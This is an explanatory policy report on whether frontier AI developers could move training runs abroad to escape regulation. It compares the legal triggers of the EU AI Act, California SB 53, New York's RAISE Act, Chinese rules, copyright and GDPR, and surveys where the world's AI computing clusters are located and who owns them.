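# Can frontier AI training move to countries with lighter rules? The concentration of computing power as a limit

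## What would it mean to move AI training to escape regulation?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks for users. A small number of companies train them on very large groups of specialised chips, most of which are in the United States. Until recently, nearly all the safety rules for these companies were voluntary. A few jurisdictions have now begun to turn some of them into legal duties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. This raises a concern, familiar from tax and finance, that a developer that dislikes one country's rules might do the work in a country with fewer. Whether it could do so depends largely on what that work involves.

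### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while a training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower data and reward it for good answers. Post-training takes less compute (computing capacity) and more human labour, though it accounts for a growing share of recent progress.

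Deployment means running the finished model for users, who may be the developer's own staff. Release is a separate decision about who gets the model, where, and whether as an online service or as downloadable weights.

That sequence leaves out most of the computing. Before the final training run, the large computation that produces the released model, a developer runs experiments at many sizes, generates artificial data and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% of it going to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure spending rather than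 calculations. Research work tends to leave chips idle more often, so its share of the calculations is probably somewhat lower than its share of the spending.

A developer could move only the final training run abroad and keep its laboratory at home, or it could move the experiments too. Moving only the final run is much less work, but whether it avoids regulation depends on what the law counts as training.

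### Why training clumps together and deployment spreads out

A cluster is a set of AI chips, in one building or several linked ones, that can work on the same computation. Training needs clusters because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly. Each chip processes part of a large batch of examples and computes how the weights should change. The chips then combine these results, update the weights and start on the next batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 100-day run with about 1.8 million of these updates, or roughly one every five seconds. At each update, the sites have to exchange an amount of data as large as the model.

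Developers prefer to put the chips for a training run on one campus, or in a few places linked by dedicated fibre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes near-perfect synchronisation among identical chips as the traditional requirement for training, and presents a Google DeepMind method for relaxing it.

Running a trained model does not require the same concentration of computing power, because each copy answers its own users without communicating with the others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of people takes many copies, and by 2024 most AI compute already went to running models rather than training them, but the copies can be in different countries.

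A model's weights are a file that can cross a border over a cable, whereas chips are physical goods that an authority can count, track and withhold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides the resulting map into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

### Four moves that go under one name

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how one does something so that less demanding rules apply. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. This worked because the tax applied at the harbour, and it would have gained the merchants nothing if the king had taxed sales in his markets instead. Every law similarly depends on some fact that brings a company under it, such as where the company trains its models,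 does business or sells. People use "leaving" or "moving" to describe at least four different actions, which change different facts and so avoid different laws.

The first is to train the model abroad while the company and its customers stay where they are. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes how Google did something similar with Google Books. Google deliberately scanned the books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and then showed the results to readers in Europe, where the scanning might have infringed copyright. AI companies could do the same. Whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU is unsettled, and that uncertainty alone gives companies some reason to train elsewhere.

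A company can move its headquarters without moving the computing cluster it trains on. Knudsen (2026) reported in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* that by July 2026 Austrian politicians had written to the EU about offering a "new home" to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The appeal was legal stability rather than lighter rules. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, asked whether regulation alone could replace American compute. Developers already rent computing from other companies, including SpaceX, which leases data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A company based in Europe could therefore go on training in Texas, but it would still be exposed to any orders the US government gave the data center's owner.

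A company can also serve users from another country. Online gambling firms have long done this, taking bets from people in countries that forbid such bets. An AI developer would run its model on foreign servers and let customers connect. This helps only if the law applies based on where the provider or its machines are, or if the government cannot enforce its law abroad.

Lastly, a developer can withhold or delay a product in one market. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a product avoids nearly any law triggered by selling it locally, but the developer loses those sales.

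Confusing the withholding of a model from a country with the relocation of its training leads to bad inferences. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, raises the concern that Britain's limited market could expose it to "regulatory flight". A company does lose little revenue by withholding a model from a small market, but the market's size has little bearing on whether anyone could train a model elsewhere.

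### The game between governments and companies

Lancieri and colleagues model these choices as a game in three steps. A government first decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, agencies and information, and enforcement costs least. Companies then comply, evade or leave the market. "Evasion" here means moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first country. It need not break any law. Withholding a product is not evasion, because the company gives up those customers.

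In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. American and European antitrust authorities extended theirs, prosecuting cartels that raised domestic prices no matter where the conspirators had made their agreement. Congress did the same with the CLOUD Act of 2018, after a court ruled that the FBI could not make Microsoft hand over emails it kept in European data centers.

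The players may repeat the steps several times. The result can be no regulation, products that comply, a mixture of compliance and successful evasion, or withdrawal. According to the article, evasion is fairly rare, even for digital goods, partly because companies anticipate the third step.

Other countries can try to attract companies with light rules and share in the savings, as Ireland did inside the EU. Extending a law abroad also has costs, since companies that face overlapping and conflicting duties lose economies of scale. The authors think this is why extraterritorial laws remain the exception, although the EU's AI Act is one.

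The second step depends largely on how hard it is to evade regulation, which varies widely. A business that relies on large, indivisible physical assets can hardly evade it, because the state can seize the assets or stop the goods at the border. A digital service can evade it easily. Frontier AI has features of both, since training depends on physical assets, as a factory does, while the weights resemble a digital service such as a gambling site. The claim that compute keeps developers from moving therefore assumes that the physical side is decisive.

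Lancieri and colleagues would probably disagree, because they expect the chip shortage to ease and good data to become the tighter constraint. But chips could become plentiful and still be mostly in one country, so their forecast does not settle whether training can move.

Their game also leaves out an important option. In it, a government responds to evasion by extending the reach of its own law. The United States might instead prevent evasion by stopping the chips, the money or the weights from leaving the country.

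### The argument in numbered premises

The closest published version of the argument is Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. (Redwood is an AI safety research group.) Its subject is a whole company leaving, and its claim is that the executive branch could block the departure and probably would. Applied to training, and broken into steps, the argument goes like this:

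1. The clusters large enough for frontier training stand mostly in the United States and allied states.
2. US export controls govern the chips that a developer would need for such a cluster elsewhere.
3. The Gulf states, the likeliest exception, are building their large sites on terms that the United States set.
4. So a developer cannot move frontier training to a lighter-touch jurisdiction, meaning one that puts fewer binding duties on frontier developers than the place it wants to leave.
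5. So regulatory arbitrage survives mostly in decisions about deployment and release.

Premise 1 would fail if even one jurisdiction with lighter rules had a big enough cluster and an owner willing to rent it to a foreign developer. It would stop mattering if developers could spread a single training run over many smaller sites in several countries. And the premise holds only for a limited time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* objected that over two years or more, the location of today's hardware hardly matters compared with where new hardware goes. The word "allied" is also a problem, because an ally may itself have lighter rules.

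Premise 2 fails if a developer can get enough capable chips from makers who do not depend on US technology, or if the United States routinely grants licences for the destinations in question. It is much weaker if a developer can rent chips that have already been exported. "Govern" also covers two claims, that a licence requirement is in force today and that a president could impose one later. Redwood Research relies heavily on the second claim. A company planning a move has to obey existing requirements, but can only guess whether a president would add new ones.

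A Gulf site of frontier size that is free of American conditions would refute premise 3. But the premise could be true and still fail to support the argument, because those conditions might govern who owns the chips and who may use them, yet leave an American developer free to train there however it likes.

Step 4 assumes that the rules the developer wants to escape are American, which the first three premises do not establish. If the developer wanted to escape European rules, concentration would make the move easier, because the largest clusters are in the United States. In a shorter account for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold read the Trump administration's executive order of January 2025 as a possible invitation to make such a move.

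Step 4 could also be correct for a reason other than the one the argument gives. If the laws apply based on where a developer sells or has a business presence, a developer that already had a suitable cluster abroad would not escape any legal duty by training there. The scarcity of foreign clusters would then not explain why training stays put.

Step 5 could be wrong in two ways. Laws that follow a product to its customers might also prevent arbitrage in deployment, leaving a developer with little choice except to stay out of the market. Or some parts of development might prove movable, most obviously post-training, which needs less compute. Internal deployment is a further gap, because a company can use a powerful model itself for months without releasing it, and a rule that begins at release would not apply. Sastry and colleagues thought that some of the worst risks could arise in that situation,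 and they argued that rules on deployment would not be enough without rules on development.

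## Which rules would a developer escape by training elsewhere?

Suppose a developer did its final training run on a large enough cluster in a country with no AI rules, then went on selling the model in the same markets as before. Which duties it escaped would depend on what brings a developer under each law. The laws that legislatures have written for frontier AI would mostly still apply, because they cover developers based on where they offer the model or what kind of company they are. Copyright law and data center permits apply on other grounds.

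### What triggers the frontier AI laws

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which gives the current text, the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The article excludes research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market. The place of training therefore doesn't affect whether the Act applies. A company that trained a model in Texas would have the full set of duties if it sold the model in Paris. It would have no duties under the Act if it trained the model in Paris but never supplied or used it in the EU.

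For a company that does intend to sell in Europe, some of those duties begin during development. Providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, roughly its potential for large-scale harm. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before the model goes on sale, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. If it does not, authorities can restrict or prohibit the model and impose fines (Friedl, 2025).

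The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other parts of Article 2 but did not change the paragraphs on foreign providers and on development before sale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. In the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, a government extends its law abroad after companies have evaded it, whereas the EU did so in the Act's original text, before any company had moved.

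California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has no territorial clause. It applies to any person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", wherever the chips are.

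Read literally, that would include a company in Hangzhou that had never done business in California. In practice, California's courts can hear a case only if it has some connection to the state, and they presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it should. A developer that trained abroad could try to use that presumption, but the argument would be hard to make for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which all have their headquarters in California and would write their safety frameworks and incident reports there wherever they trained their models.

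States have a stronger legal position when they set conditions on what companies sell locally. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of those pigs live in other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, is closer to that model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the final version tracks California's law in many respects, but the New York State Senate's text of the bill covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

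The word "developed" brings a model under the law if it was trained in New York, but this is only one of three alternative grounds. A developer that trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi would still be covered once it let New Yorkers use the model. To escape the law, it would have to give up New York customers as well as New York data centers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the narrower scope may help the law withstand legal challenges. No developer has obligations under the law yet, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

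China's main rules also apply according to where a service is offered. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop models without offering them to that public fall outside the rules. Companies that do offer them have duties that also cover training, including using data and underlying models from lawful sources and respecting intellectual property. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the Chinese internet regulator can call on other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

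The United States has no comparable federal law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 15 August 2026, there was no comprehensive federal AI statute and federal policy rested on executive orders and agencies' existing powers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, came close to making training itself the trigger for regulation. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of the most powerful models and the location of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

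Trump also tried to limit state AI regulation with a further executive order in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A president can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them by order. Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and SB 53 provides that it gives way where federal law preempts it. A developer that dislikes the state rules could therefore lobby Congress to preempt them. Lobbying would cost far less than moving a training run, and preemption would remove duties that would still apply after a move.

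### Copyright, personal data and permits

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying done in that country. Training involves a lot of copying, because developers download, store and process works. A developer that does all of this where the law permits it has generally not infringed copyright in a country that would forbid it.

Copyright law applies where the copying happens, which need not be where the chips are. A developer that collected and cleaned its data at home before sending it to a foreign cluster for the final run would already have made copies at home. To use a more permissive copyright law, it would have to move the data work too. That is easier than moving a frontier cluster, since downloading and storing text needs only ordinary servers.

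EU law lets companies copy works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of text and data, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightholder has not opted out. Rightholders can opt out with a machine-readable notice on a website, for example. In most legal debate, this copyright exception is assumed to cover AI training, although some scholars disagree. The obvious way to avoid the opt-outs is to copy the works outside the EU and bring back only the model.

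Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act says that any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs, regardless of where the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

This is the most direct attempt in any of these laws to stop a developer from benefiting by training abroad, but its legal force is uncertain. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties on their own, and the binding article requires a policy. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, finds it unclear whether a provider must comply fully, make reasonable efforts or merely have a policy on paper. Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam,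 wrote the paper for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, in a project supported by Meta and Google. The paper also raises the question of whether a company may release a model in the EU if its training was lawful where it happened but would have broken European copyright law, which the Act does not clearly answer.

The consequences of a breach also differ. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the AI Act, but as Quintais explains, a breach is not automatically copyright infringement, and rightholders cannot sue under the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has met its obligations without checking the training data work by work. A developer that copies and trains abroad can thus avoid infringement suits in Europe over the training, but still has a looser duty to a regulator.

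A developer that trains its model elsewhere can still face suits over what the model produces. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such claims are about the answers European users receive, so training the model elsewhere would not avoid them.

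Unlike copyright law, EU data protection law would mostly still apply to a developer that trained elsewhere. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves intact, covers a company's processing of personal data in the context of a European establishment, wherever the processing happens. It also covers companies with no European establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service in the United States from photographs it gathered from the web. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it because they considered that it was monitoring people in Europe. Moving a training run out of the EU could even add a duty, since the GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries.

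Rules on planning permission, grid connections, water use and emissions do depend on where the cluster is. A developer that trains in another country avoids the local versions, though the owner of the new site has to satisfy the rules there. These permits can delay a data center for years, so a company may have good reason to avoid them. But they govern the building and its power supply and don't affect whether the model is safe. A developer that trains abroad but offers its model in the EU must still record the model's known or estimated energy consumption under the AI Act's documentation rules.

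### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British case shows how much the place of training can matter in copyright. In early 2023, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the UK High Court over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Limited*, Getty alleged that Stability AI had downloaded its images in the UK and used 7.3 million of them for the first version of the model and 4.4 million for the second. Getty had to show that the copying happened in the UK, because copying elsewhere would not infringe British copyright.

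Getty dropped the training claim during the trial, by which time it accepted that there was no evidence that training and development had taken place in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports. This also ended a separate claim over database rights. Getty gave up its claim about the images that the model produced too, but this was because Stability AI had blocked the prompts in question, which in practice gave Getty what it had asked for, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's images would have been lawful in Britain.

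Getty's remaining claim tried to use the finished model to bring the foreign training under British law. UK law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule stops a publisher from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that it also applied to the weights of Stable Diffusion.

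In her High Court judgment of 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, whereas a pirated book contains the author's text. On that reasoning, the weights were not an infringing copy and the import rule did not apply.

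That may change, because Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could train abroad and still face a British copyright claim when it brought the model into the country.

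For now, the case is an example of a developer avoiding a country's law because it trained its model elsewhere, even though its offices and some of its customers were in that country. Stability AI benefited whether or not it had chosen the location for legal reasons. It did not escape copyright law altogether, because Getty also sued it in the United States. A developer that moves its copying to another country becomes subject to that country's copyright law, and gains only if that law is more permissive.

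### One training run for many markets

Companies sometimes apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide although no treaty obliges them to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" and set out five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The jurisdiction must have a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. The rules must also apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that can't easily move elsewhere to escape them, such as consumers. Finally, the company's conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical for the company to follow different standards in different markets.

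The target of a rule is inelastic if it cannot move away in response. Consumers are the usual example. When the EU sets a standard for food, its 450 million residents do not move to another country to avoid it, so producers everywhere have to meet the standard or lose those sales. Capital is elastic, and investors may move it abroad if a government taxes it heavily.

None of the frontier AI laws forbids a company to train a model in another country and bring the weights back. Whether a company can do this in practice depends on whether a suitable cluster exists elsewhere and how long the company can wait for one.

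The EU and China apply their rules to models offered to customers in their markets, so developers can't escape them by training elsewhere. If a government regulated only training, for example by requiring a licence for every large run inside its borders, developers could avoid the law by training abroad, and only the shortage of foreign clusters would stop them. The concentration of compute therefore matters most for such laws, which governments have mostly not passed.

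Bradford's other condition is that following different rules in different markets is costly. A company in that position tends to apply the strictest rule to everything it makes, as long as the market with that rule is worth keeping. If it can cheaply make one product for Europe and another for everyone else, it has no reason to apply European rules elsewhere.

Training fits this condition well because a developer normally trains one set of weights and serves every market from it. If it respects European opt-outs, the model that Americans and Indians use will also lack the excluded works. To keep those works in the model it offers elsewhere, the developer would have to do a second pre-training run without them for Europe, at close to the cost of the first. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities during training has a similar effect outside Europe, since a developer that has tested the model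 to meet EU rules does not need to test it again for other markets.

Developers can more easily limit their compliance with other duties to the countries that impose them. A developer can switch off a feature in one country, filter answers there or publish a document only where the law requires it. It can also make regional versions in post-training, though this cannot reliably remove what the model learned from particular books or photographs. Strict rules should therefore spread most when they affect the training data and least when they affect the product.

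Using one model everywhere favours the strictest rule when laws apply to sales, but it can spread the most permissive rule when they apply to the place of copying or training. A developer then needs only one permissive country in which to copy and train, and can offer the resulting model wherever the law allows. British users, for example, got Stable Diffusion even though British copyright law did not govern its training.

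There is some evidence of the first effect. The American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that helps providers meet their duties under the AI Act, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). But their signatures do not prove that they have changed how they train, and Meta declined to sign.

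### Can a government enforce its law on training abroad?

A law that applies to foreign companies may achieve little if the government cannot inspect or punish them. The AI Office has no power to send officials into a data center in Texas or Abu Dhabi. It depends largely on providers for facts about training, and it has too few staff to check that information. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030.

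A foreign company with little to lose may ignore a regulator's fines. Clearview had no office in the EU and almost no business there, and by late 2025 it had largely ignored fines from European regulators totaling more than €90 million.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that most frontier developers are in a very different position because they earn money in Europe and want to keep doing so. The AI Office can demand documents, including summaries of the training data. It can also evaluate a model through an online interface or other technical access, and require a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the regulator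 can deal with.

Much of the inspection doesn't require a visit to the cluster either. Officials or outside experts can test from Brussels whether a finished model helps with a cyberattack, because the model behaves the same way wherever it was trained. Checking whether the developer respected copyright opt-outs is much harder, because the evidence is in the training data and the records of how the developer collected it. The enforcement objection is therefore stronger against Recital 106 than against the Act's safety rules.

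It is still uncertain how hard the Commission will press. It says it will start with technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers when these are not enough. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has had its own enforcement powers for only four months.

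The American states have smaller penalties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can bring the case. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on compute. New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement naming its main owners and contacts. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, so the state could learn about a training site that its officials could never enter. It is less clear whether that protection would cover staff the developer hired abroad.

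Governments have the most leverage over a company that moves only its training run. Its offices, customers and revenue stay in the places whose rules it wants to avoid, so the governments there can still fine it or close their markets to it.

### The laws compared

The table assumes that the company, its data collection and its customers all stay where they are.

| Law | Legal hook | Status in December 2026 | Does moving only the training run escape it? |
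|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | In force; AI Office can enforce since August 2026 | No |
| California SB 53 | Having trained a frontier model, with no territorial clause | In force | No, if the developer has its headquarters in California |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No, if New Yorkers can use the model |
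| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 | No |
| Copyright | Copying in the country concerned | In force; *Getty* under appeal in the UK | Partly: copying done abroad escapes, copying done at home does not |
| EU data protection (GDPR) | An EU establishment, or serving or monitoring people in the EU | In force | Mostly no |
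| Planning, power and environmental permits | Location of the data center | In force, varying by place | Yes, but the new site needs its own |

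## Where is the world's AI computing capacity?

If a government regulated training itself, a developer could escape the law only by finding a large enough cluster in another country. Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have or where they keep them, so researchers estimate both from trade records, announcements and satellite images. Every method misses something, but the main estimates all put roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States.

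### National shares

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count, so researchers usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing speed. In Globaia's (2026) published copy of Epoch AI's site data, one Nvidia B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and one H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as about 0.15.

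About 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to the most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Imports alone would understate China's share, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute there, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports.

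For an earlier estimate, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, published rankings and other public sources for individual computing clusters. They included clusters that had at least 1% of the speed of the world's fastest when they opened, and found about 500 for the years 2019 to 2025. By March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these clusters' combined performance and China about 15%.

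That dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. It includes about half of Meta's clusters and none of Apple's, and one large addition could shift the totals noticeably. Pilz and colleagues still trust the national shares because they checked them against other data. The customs estimate also supports the American figure, since it comes from a very different method and is within three percentage points of it.

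The estimates for China differ more, partly because of the units. The 15% figure is based on speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and on that measure China had about a fifth as much compute as the United States. The same paper gives totals in H100e, which take into account faster 8-bit arithmetic on chips that support it, of 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. On that measure, China had about an eighth as much as the United States.

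Measuring capacity in electrical power makes China's share look larger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, puts China at 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work. In the Globaia data, for example, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has four times the power capacity of a site in Norway run by the cloud company CoreWeave, but holds about 32,000 H100e compared with 51,000 at the Norwegian site.

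China's total is also harder to observe. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up roughly a third of the country's compute, may appear in customs records under another country or not at all. A Federal Reserve note (2026) that used Epoch AI's cluster data treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Correcting for these gaps is unlikely to bring China near the American total.

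### The largest sites

National shares don't show whether any one place has enough chips for a frontier run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million H100e when the database launched. If 18% of that compute is outside the United States and China, it would be 2.7 million H100e, nearly twice the largest American site today, but divided among many owners and buildings.

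To build its database of individual sites, Epoch AI looks for large AI data centers in company announcements, permits and news reports, then studies each one with satellite images. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

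The database now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first by compute, with almost 1.5 million H100e, and the next four sites are also in the United States. The table compares those five with some of the larger or better documented sites in other countries. It omits many American sites that are bigger than most of the foreign ones.

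| Site | Country | Owner of the chips | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
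| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | 584,000 | 473 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 | 72 |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave | 51,000 | 42 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | Firmus | 46,000 | 41 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 |

China's best-known recent site is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at around 100,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's.

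The Malaysian site is the main surprise, because it means that the very large sites are no longer all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), it is already operating and cost about $17.9 billion. Its 584,000 H100e is nearly three times the compute of the original Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and was the world's largest cluster in March 2025. However, Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center whether or not a network connects them, and a site can serve many customers at once, so the Malaysian site's full capacity may never have been used for one task.

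These rankings go out of date within weeks. In early November 2026, Epoch AI still had New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 by power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of all AI compute ever sold was sold in the past nine months. As the LessWrong commenter quoted earlier against the concentration argument pointed out, a country that bought most of the next two years' chips could overturn the present shares.

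### Planned sites

The data centers under construction give little sign that frontier AI training will soon move to countries with lighter rules. The five in Epoch AI's list that will be largest when finished are all in the United States. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is expected to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI lists a planned data center only once building has started and completion looks likely.

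Counting announced sites gives a very different picture. TRG Datacenters' ranking *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100e and China seventh with 400,000. The Emirati figure is larger than all the computing capacity that had been delivered worldwide when Epoch AI launched its site database. TRG Datacenters apparently added planned sites to working ones. An older cluster table from Epoch AI lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes the Stargate UAE project, at about 20 million H100e. That figure was a very rough guess based on the campus's announced power supply and a completion date of 2030.

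Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It expects these projects to barely reduce the American share of AI compute, which it puts at a little under 70% in 2031, measured in power. The forecast assumes that Europe does not change its policies and that most announced European projects go ahead.

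### Ownership and use

The country where a cluster stands, the company that owns its chips and the developer that uses them are often unrelated. Five American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their share is close to the 72% share for the United States, but that figure measures where the chips are, not who owns them. The hyperscalers also own chips in other countries, including those in Indonesia described in Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026), and the largest cluster in America belongs to SpaceX, which is not one of the five.

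Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and runs the site for OpenAI. Such developers have no hardware to ship abroad, so they would have to persuade their cloud company to supply a foreign cluster or find another company that would.

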